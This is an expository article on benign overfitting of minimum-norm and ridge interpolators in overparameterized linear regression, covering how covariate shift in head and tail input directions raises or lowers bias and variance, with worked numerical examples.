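# Benign overfitting under covariate shift

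## Interpolation, covariate shift and why fitting noise can be harmless

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training labels exactly, including their random errors, and still predicts new data almost as well as the best possible predictor. Deep neural networks trained to classify images still predicted reasonably well after fitting every training example, even when experimenters had added a good deal of noise to the labels. This conflicted with textbooks, which had long used an exact fit to noisy data as the standard example of a bad model. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation in the simplest setting where the effect might appear and worked out which kinds of data allow it.

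Their analysis assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is rarely true for models in use. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Whether fitting noise exactly remains harmless under such a shift depends on why it was harmless without one, so that mechanism needs explaining first.

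Linear regression is very different from a neural network, but very wide networks trained by gradient descent from a suitable random start behave approximately like linear models on a very large set of features. Bartlett and colleagues point out that these features violate the assumptions of their own analysis, so the similarity suggests, but doesn't establish, that their results carry over to such networks.

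### The regression problem

The training data consist of n examples. Each has an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y, which is a single number. The labels follow

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β is a list of d true coefficients and ε is noise with mean zero and variance v², independent of the input. Stacking the inputs as rows gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and y also stands for the list of all n labels. The problem is overparameterized: d is larger than n, so the model has more adjustable coefficients than examples.

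The training inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_S, where S stands for source. Rotating the coordinates makes Σ_S diagonal, with its eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_d on the diagonal. Each new coordinate is a direction in the input space, and λ_i is the variance of the training inputs along direction i.

Fitting the labels exactly means solving Xb = y for the coefficients b. With n equations and d unknowns there are infinitely many solutions, and they can differ wildly on new inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients ‖b‖²:

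β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to this solution, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) uses that fact to justify the field's attention to this solution. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the end point stays in the span of those inputs. A component outside that span would lengthen b without improving the fit.

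Ridge regression gives up the exact fit. It minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + γ‖b‖², where the ridge penalty γ sets the cost of large coefficients, and its solution is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹y,

with I the identity matrix. As γ falls to zero, this becomes the minimum-norm interpolator.

Several papers use λ for both the eigenvalues and the penalty, but here λ_i is always an eigenvalue of Σ_S and γ is always the penalty. Some papers also average the squared errors over the n examples before adding the penalty, so a penalty of a in their convention corresponds to γ = na here. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) warn in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that this choice alters conclusions about large samples. As n grows, a fixed γ matters less and less, whereas a fixed a keeps shrinking the coefficients, so the estimate never converges to the truth.

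### What changes under covariate shift

Suppose the training data come from a source distribution and the test data from a target distribution. Under covariate shift, the distribution of x differs between the two, but the distribution of y given x is the same. In the linear model, this means β is the same for both.

Suppose a gas company predicts each household's daily consumption from outdoor temperature, wind, floor area and a few hundred other readings. The training data come from a mild winter, and the next winter is severe. Houses still lose heat in the same way, so the same readings imply the same expected consumption, but cold and windy days are now common and were rare in the training data. If half the households had replaced their boilers with heat pumps between the two winters, the relation between readings and consumption would have changed, and this would no longer be covariate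 shift.

For squared error, the target inputs matter only through the matrix Σ_T, the average of xxᵀ over the target distribution. Σ_T is the target covariance when the target inputs have mean zero. When their mean is not zero, as in the severe winter, Σ_T also reflects the shift in the mean. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume only that Σ_T exists
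 when it comes to the target inputs, so it need not be diagonal in the coordinates that make Σ_S diagonal.

Excess risk is a model's expected squared error on a given distribution minus that of the best possible predictor. A shift is beneficial if the same fitted model has a lower excess risk on the target than on the source, and harmful if it has a higher one. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) call harmful shifts malignant in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*.

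### Bias and variance on the target

On a new target example the prediction error is y − xᵀβ̂ = ε + xᵀ(β − β̂). The new noise ε is independent of everything else, so squaring and averaging gives the noise variance, which no predictor can avoid, plus a term that depends on how far β̂ lies from β. Subtracting the unavoidable part leaves

excess risk = (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ_T (β̂ − β).

Next, put the training labels y = Xβ + ε into the formula for the interpolator, ε now standing for the list of n training noises. The coefficient error falls into two pieces:

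β̂ − β = −(I − P)β + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, with P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix P projects onto the span of the training inputs. The first piece is therefore the part of the true coefficients that lies at right angles to every training input. The data carry no information about that part, and the interpolator sets it to zero. The second piece is what the training noise does to the coefficients. When one averages the excess risk over the noise, the product of the two pieces vanishes because the noise has mean zero, which leaves a sum of bias and variance:

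bias = βᵀ(I − P) Σ_T (I − P)β

variance = v² tr(Σ_T Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It appears because, for independent noises of variance v² and any square matrix M, the average of εᵀMε is v² tr(M). Here M is (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣ_TXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and cyclically reordering its factors inside the trace gives the formula above. For ridge regression, XXᵀ + γI replaces XXᵀ in every inverse, including the one inside P.

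These formulas are exact for any given set of training inputs. Σ_T appears once in each and is the only term that depends on the target. Training fixes the coefficient errors, so the shift changes only how much an error in each direction adds to the target risk. The next section explains how the ratio of target to source variance in each direction affects that amount. To find where the errors lie, it is enough to set Σ_T = Σ_S.

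### Where the noise goes

Head directions are the k input directions with large source variance, and tail directions are the many others with small variance. A small example illustrates the mechanism and will be used again when the target inputs shift. It has n = 100 training examples, and the inputs have 10 head directions, each with variance 1, and 10,000 tail directions, each with variance 0.001. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues call this two-level pattern a spike model.

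| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | n | 100 |
| Input dimension | d | 10,010 |
| Head directions | k | 10 |
| Variance of each head direction | λ_1 to λ_10 | 1 |
| Variance of each tail direction | λ_11 to λ_10010 | 0.001 |
| Tail sum | S | 10 |
| Ridge penalty | γ | 0 |
| Noise variance | v² | left free |

The tail sum S is the total variance in the tail, here 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The ten head directions also have a total variance of 10, so the tail contributes as much variance to the inputs as the head does, although each tail direction contributes only 0.001.

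The tail parts of two different training inputs each have a squared length of about S = 10. Their inner product is a sum of 10,000 tiny terms with random signs, and its typical size is the square root of the sum of squared tail eigenvalues, √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, so the two are almost at right angles. The n × n matrix of inner products among all n tail parts, X_tail X_tailᵀ, has entries near 10 on its diagonal and around ±0.1 elsewhere, which makes it roughly S times the identity. The small entries together spread its eigenvalues a little. For normally distributed inputs, random matrix theory puts them between about 8.1 and 12.1.

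Since XXᵀ is the sum of a head part and a tail part, it is close to X_head X_headᵀ + S·I. The head coefficients of the interpolator are then approximately

X_headᵀ(X_head X_headᵀ + S·I)⁻¹y,

and this is the ridge formula, applied to the head alone, with S in the place of γ. Nobody chose a penalty. The tail supplied one, and Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, call it implicit regularization.

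Because the head reduces to ordinary ridge regression, each head coefficient is multiplied by about nλ_i/(nλ_i + S), here 100/110, so the fit recovers about 91 percent of the head signal and misses 9 percent. The squared error from this shrinkage is just under 0.01 times the squared length of the head part of β. Noise adds the classical error for estimating ten coefficients from a hundred examples, which is v² times k/n, or 0.1 v².

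Ten head coefficients cannot reproduce a hundred noisy labels, however, so the interpolator must use the tail coefficients to fit the leftover noise. These coefficients are a weighted sum of the tails of the training inputs, in which each example's weight is roughly its leftover noise divided by 10. The inner product of an example's tail with itself is about 10, so the prediction on that example includes its leftover noise in full. The inner product of its tail with a new input's tail is only about ±0.1, so the example adds only one percent of its leftover noise to the new prediction. A hundred such contributions with random signs add up to about √100 times one percent, or a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which corresponds to a variance of 0.01 v².

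The total is about 0.11 v² of variance and about 0.01 times the squared signal size of bias. Memorising the noise perfectly has added about a tenth of the error one would expect from a careless argument, and most of that error comes from the ten head coefficients, which even a sensible small model would have to estimate.

The averaging that damps noise in the tail damps any signal there equally. Tsigler and Bartlett show this by removing the head, so that all d directions have equal variance. When d is far larger than n, the training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace, which captures only a fraction n/d of the squared length of β. The variance is then small, about n/d times v², but the model has learnt almost nothing and predicts values close to zero on new inputs.

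They also illustrate this in one dimension, with 60 noisy observations of the function cos(3x). Least squares on the first three cosine features, cos(x) to cos(3x), recovers the curve well. With 50 features, close to the number of observations, noise dominates the fit. With 2,000 features of equal weight, the fit passes through every observation and drops to zero in between, which is the headless case just described. Dividing the m-th feature by m, so that high frequencies count for less, recovers the curve again, because the low frequencies now carry the signal and the high frequencies absorb the noise. The last two fits differ only in the relative size of the features.

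### When the data allow it

To turn this picture into a theorem one has to say how many tail directions are enough and how evenly they must share the variance. Bartlett and colleagues use two counts for the purpose, the effective ranks of the tail:

r_k = S / λ_{k+1} and R_k = S² / (λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_d²).

If m tail directions have equal variance, the counts r_k and R_k both equal m. If a few of these directions have much larger variance than the rest, both counts drop, and r_k drops faster than R_k. In every case, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². In the running example, r_10 = R_10 = 10,000. With a ridge penalty, γ + S replaces S in both numerators.

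The split between head and tail follows from the first count. One takes k to be the smallest number for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant larger than 1, so that what remains beyond the head is high-dimensional compared with the sample. In the example, leaving even one head direction in the tail would give r_9 = 11, far below 100, and the rule therefore picks k = 10. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if no such k exists below a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance. If one does exist, then up to constant factors

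variance ≈ v² (k/n + n/R_k).

The first term is the error from estimating the head, and the second is the error that memorised noise adds through the tail. In the example, these terms are 0.1 and 0.01.

For a sequence of problems with growing n, with the inputs scaled so that the largest eigenvalue is 1, the covariance is called benign if the ratios r_0/n, k/n and n/R_k all go to zero. Here r_0 is the total variance of the input divided by its largest eigenvalue. It controls the bias, since a large total variance means heavy built-in shrinkage. These conditions are sufficient for the excess risk to go to zero, and also necessary except for a logarithmic factor in the first. In the example, the ratios are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* studies interpolators that minimise other measures of coefficient size, and recovers these criteria in the Euclidean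 case.

The conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the tail must spread over many more than n directions while the total variance stays small compared with n. When the inputs have infinitely many directions and a covariance that does not change with n, very few spectra meet both requirements. Among eigenvalues that decay like i^(−α) times (ln i)^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 work. Their decay is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. (These exponents α and β are unrelated to the coefficients.) Many more spectra work in finite dimension, provided d grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that decay exponentially, which alone would not make overfitting benign, and add the same small variance to every direction, as faint measurement noise in the inputs might. Overfitting is then benign if and only if the number of directions grows faster than n and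 the added variance, summed over all of them, is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

Their account of the bias was cruder than their account of the variance. In the running example their upper bound on the bias is at least √(r_0/n) ≈ 0.45 times the squared signal size, before any constants, when the true figure is near 0.01. Tsigler and Bartlett closed this gap and brought in the ridge penalty at the same time. Up to constants, their bounds are

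bias ≲ (λ_{k+1}β_{k+1}² + … + λ_dβ_d²) + (β_1²/λ_1 + … + β_k²/λ_k) · ((γ + S)/n)²

variance ≲ v² (k/n + n(λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_d²)/(γ + S)²).

The first bracket of the bias is the signal in the tail, all of which the bound treats as lost. The second is the head signal lost to a total penalty of γ + S. In the example, with γ = 0 and no signal in the tail, the bias is (10/100)² = 0.01 times the squared signal size, as before. Adding an explicit penalty of γ = 10 would cut the tail's noise term from 0.01 v² to 0.0025 v² but raise the bias from 0.01 to 0.04 times the squared signal size, which would make the total error worse unless the noise is strong. Because the tail already acts as a penalty, the best γ can be negative. Tsigler and Bartlett show that this happens when the noise and the tail signal are weak compared with the head signal, and the tail's effective rank jumps to far more than n.

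Whether overfitting is benign depends on more than the covariance. Bartlett and colleagues assumed that the coordinates of the input, in the rotated system, are independent. Tsigler and Bartlett instead require that, with high probability, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of X_tail X_tailᵀ + γI lie within a constant factor of each other. In the example that factor is about 12.1/8.1, or 1.5. They show how this requirement can fail by taking any well-behaved input distribution and multiplying each input by √2 or zero according to a coin toss. The covariance stays the same, but about half the training inputs become zero, so XXᵀ has no inverse and no linear model can fit all the labels. Real data are seldom this extreme, but inputs whose overall size varies greatly are common, and for them the effective ranks alone can mislead.

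The bounds are also tight only in a limited sense. The matching lower bound on the variance requires independent coordinates, and the one on the bias holds on average over true coefficients with random signs. Someone who knows more about a particular problem may be able to improve on these bounds.

All these statements hold only up to constants that the proofs leave unspecified, but 0.11 and 0.01 are still meaningful as numbers in the running example. The 2022 paper by Mallinar and colleagues uses a closed-form approximation to the test error that has no free constants. Its derivation relies on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but the approximation agrees closely with simulations even at moderate n. For the running example, its equations give a variance of 0.098 v² and a bias of 0.011 times the squared signal size.

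### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Strictly, the term "benign overfitting" describes how an interpolating model's expected test error behaves in the limit as the sample size n grows, not its performance on a single data set. The same 2022 paper distinguishes three cases. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the best possible predictor, so that the excess risk goes to zero. It is tempered if the error converges to a finite value above that level, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound.

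For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, the rate at which the eigenvalues decay determines whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic. If they decay like i^(−α) with α above 1, the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to α times the noise variance v². The excess error is then (α − 1)v², which is half the noise variance for α = 1.5, and more data does not remove it. This is tempered overfitting. Spectra that decay faster than any such power give catastrophic overfitting, at least in the cases the paper covers, and spectra that decay more slowly give benign overfitting. Any fixed positive ridge penalty γ also makes the fit benign, but the model then no longer interpolates. In the paper's experiments, neural networks trained to an exact fit were mostly tempered.

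The running example can produce any of these outcomes as n grows. Suppose the ten head directions stay fixed and the tail has n² directions of variance n^(−3/2), which gives the numbers in the table when n = 100. The tail sum is then √n, the variance is of order 11v²/n, and the bias is of order 1/n times the squared signal size. The variance and bias both shrink toward zero as n grows, and are a hundred times smaller at n = 10,000 than at n = 100, so the overfitting is benign. If the tail has only 100n directions, with the same tail sum, the leakage term n/R_k stays at 0.01 as n grows and the overfitting is tempered. If the dimension always equals the number of examples, XXᵀ has eigenvalues close to zero, its inverse magnifies the noise without limit, and the overfitting is catastrophic.

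If the input distribution stays as it is in the table, adding examples can increase the interpolator's variance. More data improves the estimate of the head, but each new example also adds noise to a tail that stays the same size. The sum k/n + n/R_k is smallest at about n = 316, where it is 0.063. Beyond that point the variance rises with every added example, until n exceeds d and an exact fit is no longer possible.

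## How rescaling the input directions changes the interpolator's error

Suppose the target inputs vary along the same directions as the source inputs, but by different amounts. The covariance matrices Σ_S and Σ_T then share their eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ_i for Σ_S and τ_i for Σ_T along the i-th eigenvector, for i = 1, …, d. Mallinar and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for this case in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*.

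When Σ_T is diagonal, the formula for the excess risk has no cross terms:

excess risk on the target = τ_1(β̂_1 − β_1)² + … + τ_d(β̂_d − β_d)².

Direction i contributes λ_i(β̂_i − β_i)² to the source error. The shift doesn't change the fitted coefficients, so the direction contributes τ_i/λ_i times as much to the target error. This holds for any training set and any linear model, whether or not it interpolates. Predicting the effect of a shift therefore requires knowing how the source error is divided among the directions.

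### The variance

For the minimum-norm interpolator, Mallinar and colleagues bound the variance above and below. They assume independent input coordinates and a tail with many more effective directions than there are examples, as Bartlett and colleagues did. Up to constant factors,

variance ≈ v² [ (τ_1/λ_1 + … + τ_k/λ_k)/n + n(λ_{k+1}τ_{k+1} + … + λ_dτ_d)/S² ].

With no shift, each τ_i equals λ_i and the expression becomes the familiar v²(k/n + n/R_k).

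In a head direction, the model estimates a coefficient from n examples whose inputs have variance λ_i. As in any low-dimensional regression, the noise in that coefficient has variance of about v²/(nλ_i), because more widely spread inputs make a slope easier to estimate. The prediction at a target input multiplies this error by the input's coordinate in that direction, which has variance τ_i, so the noise adds about (v²/n)(τ_i/λ_i) to the expected squared error on the target.

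In a tail direction, the coefficient is a sum of the training inputs' coordinates, each weighted by roughly that example's leftover noise divided by S. Adding up the n terms gives a coefficient variance of about v²nλ_i/S². This variance grows with λ_i because the model fits the noise using the tail directions, and wider directions take up more of it. Multiplying by τ_i gives v²nλ_i²/S² times τ_i/λ_i. The ratio τ_i/λ_i therefore appears in both parts of the error, although the coefficient noise falls with λ_i in the head and rises with it in the tail.

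The ratio would not appear if the training inputs changed in the same way as the test inputs. In this setting, Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, add directions with a variance of a million to a benign covariance and find that the interpolator's variance changes only in proportion to the number of directions added. A high-variance direction makes the test inputs larger, but it also makes its estimated coefficient more precise, and the two effects cancel. Under covariate shift only the test inputs grow, so multiplying the target variance of a head direction by a million multiplies that direction's error by a million.

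Error in a head direction depends on the ratio of target variance to source variance, so the same added variance can increase error proportionally more in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one. If two head directions have source variances of 100 and 1, target variances of 101 and 2 raise the first direction's error by one percent and double the second's.

### The bias

The signal that the fit misses follows the same rule. The interpolator shrinks the coefficient in direction i by a fraction of about S/(nλ_i + S), so that direction contributes roughly

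τ_iβ_i² · (S/(nλ_i + S))²

to the bias on the target. In the head, where nλ_i is much larger than S, this is close to (τ_i/λ_i) · (β_i²/λ_i) · (S/n)². In the tail it is close to τ_iβ_i², because the model learns almost nothing there. These are the terms in Tsigler and Bartlett's bias bound, each multiplied by target variance over source variance. Their argument for a lower bound also carries over: if the true coefficients have random signs, the average bias is at least a constant times the sum of these terms.

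An upper bound on the bias is harder to prove, because signal missed in one direction causes errors in others. The interpolator has to reproduce the training labels exactly, so it must use other coefficients to fit whatever part of the head signal it has shrunk away, as it does with label noise. Signal missed in a direction with low target variance can therefore cause errors in a direction with high target variance. Mallinar and colleagues prove an upper bound, but it is larger than the lower bound suggests. Tang and colleagues point out that it is looser than Tsigler and Bartlett's bound even when source and target coincide, so the shift does not cause the gap. The upper and lower bounds on the variance do not have this gap.

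### Four kinds of shift

The simplest shifts multiply every head variance by one number, α, and every tail variance by another, β. (In the rest of this section β without a subscript is this multiplier, and β_i is still the true coefficient in direction i.) The excess risk on the target is then exactly α times the head's part of the source excess risk plus β times the tail's part. For the variance, the two parts are about k/n and n/R_k, so

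variance on the target ≈ v²(α k/n + β n/R_k).

The shift is beneficial if at least one multiplier is below 1 and neither exceeds 1, because neither part of the error grows. It is harmful if at least one multiplier exceeds 1 and neither is below 1. Neither result requires an approximation, and both hold for the bias as well as the variance. If one multiplier is above 1 and the other is below 1, the effect depends on which part of the source error is larger.

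Mallinar and colleagues call overparameterization severe when the head's noise term k/n dominates the variance, and mild when the tail's noise term n/R_k does. The terms are equal at R_k = n²/k. A shift that strengthens the head and weakens the tail (α above 1, β below 1) increases the variance in the severe regime and reduces it in the mild one. A shift that weakens the head and strengthens the tail does the opposite. Even a model with five times as many coefficients as examples can be in the mild regime.

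In the running example, with n = 100 and k = 10, the head and tail terms are equal at R_k = 1,000. The example has 10,000 tail directions, which put it in the severe regime, with a head term of 0.1 and a tail term of 0.01. Replacing the tail with 500 directions of variance 0.02 each gives a mild version. The tail sum S is still 10, so the implicit ridge penalty on the head is unchanged, but R_k falls to 500 and the tail term rises to 0.2. Doubling the head variances and cutting the tail variances to a tenth nearly doubles the total in the severe version, from 0.11 to 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.201. In the mild version, the same shift lowers the total from 0.30 to 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22.

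| Variance divided by v² | 10,000 tail directions | Near-exact value | 500 tail directions | Near-exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| α = 2, β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| α = 0.5, β = 2 | 0.07 | 0.063 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The pattern reverses in the last row, where halving the head variances and doubling the tail variances helps the model with 10,000 tail directions and hurts the one with 500. Both models were trained on samples of the same size, have the same tail sum and are tested under the same shift.

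Bounds that hold only up to a constant cannot tell 0.20 from 0.11, so the near-exact values come from the constant-free approximation that gave 0.098 v² earlier. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues set out the formula for the case without a shift. It uses a number κ, chosen so that the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + κ) over all directions equals n. This κ is a more accurate version of S/n, and in the severe example it is 0.109 instead of 0.1. Carrying a separate target variance through the same calculation gives

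variance ≈ v² · Σ_i λ_iτ_i/(λ_i + κ)² / (n − Σ_i λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)²).

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues also prove that the unshifted version agrees with k/n + n/R_k up to constants, provided k is the number of directions with variance at least κ and is at most n/2. In the running example, the simple expression is off by 9 to 12 percent, but it rises and falls correctly with every change.

For a mixed shift, the effect reverses where the gain in one part equals the loss in the other, which happens at

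R_k = (n²/k) · (1 − β)/(α − 1).

This gives 900 tail directions for α = 2 and β = 0.1, and 2,000 for α = 0.5 and β = 2. Under the near-exact formula, both points are within about one percent of these values. The reversal can also lie far from the boundary between the regimes. With α = 1.1 and β = 0.1, it occurs at 9,000 tail directions. A tail of 5,000 equal directions counts as severe here, but this shift would still lower the variance from 0.12 to 0.112. The regime alone determines whether a shift raises or lowers the variance only when one noise term is many times the other; otherwise, the result also depends on the sizes of α and β.

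As the number of tail directions grows, the effect of each mixed shift on the variance reverses once. In a smaller problem with n = 60 training examples and k = 10 head directions, the boundary between the regimes is at 60²/10 = 360 tail directions by the simple formula, because R_k equals the number of tail directions in any two-level spectrum. The shift with α = 2 and β = 0.1 lowers the variance below 324 tail directions and raises it above that. The shift with α = 0.5 and β = 2 raises the variance up to 720 tail directions and lowers it beyond that. These figures assume independent coordinates and exactly shared eigenvectors, and real data may not meet either condition. Mallinar and colleagues also report beneficial and harmful shifts in experiments on real image data and with fully connected neural networks.

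### More examples can reverse the effect of a shift

The boundary n²/k grows with the square of the sample size, so more data can move a problem from the severe regime to the mild one even if its distributions stay the same. If the running example keeps its 10,000 tail directions but has 400 training examples instead of 100, the head term falls to 0.025 and the tail term rises to 0.04. The shift with α = 2 and β = 0.1, which nearly doubled the variance with 100 examples, now lowers it from 0.065 to 0.054.

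Under the opposite shift, the larger sample is worse in absolute terms. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the target variance is 0.07 for 100 examples and about 0.093 for 400. The extra examples improve the head coefficients, where the target has little variance, and the noise they add to the tail counts double. The target variance is smallest at about

n = √(α k R_k/β),

which is 158 for this shift, 316 without any shift and about 1,400 for α = 2 and β = 0.1. All of this assumes that the model interpolates however large the sample is. A ridge penalty would change the trade-off.

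### What extra tail directions can and cannot do

Adding tail directions while holding the tail sum S fixed shrinks the tail's contribution n/R_k. A target that multiplies the tail variances by β also multiplies this contribution by β, which adds little error if the contribution was already small. For β = 10, the increase in variance would be 1.8 v² with 500 tail directions, 0.09 v² with 10,000, and 0.0009 v² with a million.

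Extra tail directions give the head no comparable benefit, because its noise term, k/n, does not depend on R_k. In the running example, doubling the head variances on the target adds about 0.1 v² to the error whether the tail has 10,000 directions or a million. Only more training examples, less label noise or a stronger penalty would reduce this added error, and a stronger penalty would increase the bias.

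In a very high-dimensional model, nearly all the variance on the target comes from the head, and the shift affects that variance only through α. A severely overparameterized model is therefore robust to noise in the tail and about as sensitive to head shifts as an ordinary regression on the k head directions.

The benefit is also limited to the error from label noise. Extra tail directions do not recover true signal in the tail, and the bias from that lost signal grows in proportion to β. Suppose the tail signal accounts for 0.1 v² of the variance in the source labels, and the head signal is negligible. Under the shift with α = 0.5 and β = 2, the variance in the severe example falls from 0.11 v² to 0.07 v², but the bias from the lost signal rises from 0.1 v² to 0.2 v². Their sum rises from about 0.21 v² to 0.27 v², so the shift is harmful even though it reduces the variance.

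In the mild regime, a shift that reduces variance can still increase the total error if there is signal in the head. With 500 tail directions, α = 2 and β = 0.1, the near-exact formula gives a fall in variance of 0.086 v². If all the signal is in the head, the corresponding calculation gives a rise in bias from 0.009 to 0.015 times the squared signal size. The shift therefore reduces the total error only while the squared signal size is below about 14 times the noise variance. When the data has little noise, the change in error depends mainly on the bias, and the bias from head signal grows roughly in proportion to α.

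Real shifts seldom multiply the variances of all head directions by one number and those of all tail directions by another. The variance formula still applies if α is the plain average of τ_i/λ_i over the head and β is the average of the same ratio over the tail, weighted by λ_i². For example, if a shift quadruples the variance of one of ten head directions and leaves the other nine unchanged, α = 1.3. The bias can't in general be calculated from such an average, because the signal may lie entirely in the direction whose variance quadrupled.

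### How much the shared eigenvectors matter

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* assumes shared eigenvectors, which make it possible to treat each direction separately. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024), which studies a single interpolator fitted to pooled source and target data, makes the same assumption in its analysis of covariate shift. It leaves the general case to later work, describing it as "fairly technical".

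The assumption excludes many ordinary shifts. In the gas company's data, temperature and wind might be nearly unrelated in a mild winter, while in a severe one the coldest days are also the windiest. This correlation rotates the main directions of variation relative to the source's. A change in the average input usually breaks the assumption too. If the target inputs have the source covariance but a mean of μ, then Σ_T = Σ_S + μμᵀ. Its off-diagonal entries are the products μ_iμ_j, which are all zero only if the mean has moved along a single source direction.

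If the coordinates of the training inputs are independent and symmetric about zero, the formulas above still give the average variance when Σ_T is not diagonal, with τ_i as its i-th diagonal entry. Normally distributed inputs meet this condition in the rotated system. Flipping the sign of coordinate i in every training input then gives an equally likely data set. The flip leaves XXᵀ unchanged and reverses the sign of the noise error in coefficient i, but not in any other coefficient. The product of the noise errors in two different coefficients therefore averages to zero over training sets. The off-diagonal entries of Σ_T multiply these products, so they don't affect the average variance.

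The bias has no such cancellation, because the interpolator shrinks every head coefficient toward zero. If two head coefficients are equal and the fit misses the same fraction of each, their errors have the same sign. If these two directions also have equal target variances and a target correlation of ρ, their direct contribution to the bias is proportional to 1 + ρ, so perfect correlation doubles it compared with no correlation, and perfect negative correlation removes it. An analysis that assumes shared eigenvectors misses this effect whenever the two source variances differ. If they are equal, as in the running example, rotating the coordinates within the head removes the correlation and multiplies the two target variances by 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The assumption then rules out only correlations between head and tail. A tiny difference between two source variances can therefore make the theorem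 inapplicable, although it hardly changes the model's error. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any target covariance.

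## Conditions on the target covariance that keep overfitting benign

Tang and colleagues bound the excess risk of ridge regression for any target whose second-moment matrix Σ_T is finite. Setting the ridge penalty γ to 0 gives the bound for the minimum-norm interpolator. The target inputs may have any mean and correlations, and extreme values may be common.

The other restrictions are mainly on the source. The training inputs must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that after rescaling to unit variance, extreme values in any direction are no more likely than under a normal distribution of some fixed width. As in Tsigler and Bartlett's work, the eigenvalues of X_tail X_tailᵀ + γI must lie within a factor L of each other with high probability. In addition, n must be smaller than r_k. Unlike Mallinar and colleagues, Tang and colleagues do not assume independent coordinates.

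### The four factors

Let Σ_S,head and Σ_T,head be the k × k blocks of the two matrices for the head directions, and Σ_S,tail and Σ_T,tail the blocks for the tail. The bounds use three matrices:

T = Σ_S,head^(−1/2) Σ_T,head Σ_S,head^(−1/2), U = Σ_S,tail Σ_T,tail, V = Σ_S,tail².

T is the covariance matrix of the target's head inputs after each coordinate is divided by its source standard deviation. Its i-th diagonal entry is τ_i/λ_i, where τ_i is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ_T. (As a subscript, T still means target.) U is the product of the source and target tails, and V is the value of U without a shift. Only their traces matter. Over the tail, tr(U) is the sum of λ_iτ_i and tr(V) is the sum of λ_i².

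Write B₀ for Tsigler and Bartlett's bias bound without a shift and ‖M‖ for the largest eigenvalue of M. With high probability over the training inputs, and up to a constant that depends on L and the sub-Gaussian width,

variance ≲ v² [ (k/n) · tr(T)/k + (n/R_k) · tr(U)/tr(V) ]

bias ≲ B₀ · [ ‖T‖ + (n/r_k) · ‖Σ_T,tail‖/‖Σ_S,tail‖ ].

| Factor | What it multiplies | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| tr(T)/k | Head noise, k/n | Average ratio of target to source variance over the head |
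| tr(U)/tr(V) | Tail noise, n/R_k | The same average over the tail, weighted by λ_i² |
| ‖T‖ | Bias bound, B₀ | Largest such ratio along any line through the head space |
| (n/r_k) · ‖Σ_T,tail‖/‖Σ_S,tail‖ | Bias bound, B₀ | Largest target variance along any line through the tail space, divided by (γ + S)/n |

The two variance factors are the averages that replaced the multipliers α and β for uneven shifts in the previous section. The bias factors use maxima because the missed signal may lie in the worst direction. If the ten head variances stay the same but every pair of head coordinates now has a correlation of 0.5, the average tr(T)/k is still 1, but the maximum ‖T‖ is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

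The bounds have no term for correlations between the head and the tail. The prediction error on a target input is the sum of a head part a and a tail part b, and (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². Separate bounds on a² and b² therefore bound the squared error up to a factor of 2, whatever the correlation.

The sample size n also has to be large enough. Depending on the shift, the required n grows at a rate between k and k³, and it grows fastest when the target inputs lie mostly along a single head direction. The constants are large too. Even with equal head variances, the proof needs n > 64k, which means more than 640 examples in the running example, which has only 100. The factors still indicate how the error scales there, but the numbers below need a direct calculation to support them.

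### Two cases with known answers

Without a shift, T is the identity and U equals V, so the first three factors are 1. The fourth is n/r_k, which is below 1 by assumption. The bounds then reduce to Tsigler and Bartlett's, up to a factor of 2 in the bias.

If neither distribution has a tail, the problem reduces to ordinary regression on k directions. The variance bound becomes v² tr(T)/n, which equals v² tr(Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T)/n by the cyclic property of the trace. The bias vanishes as γ goes to zero. For normally distributed inputs, the exact average variance of least squares is v² tr(Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T)/(n − k − 1), or 0.112 v² when k = 10, n = 100 and there is no shift.

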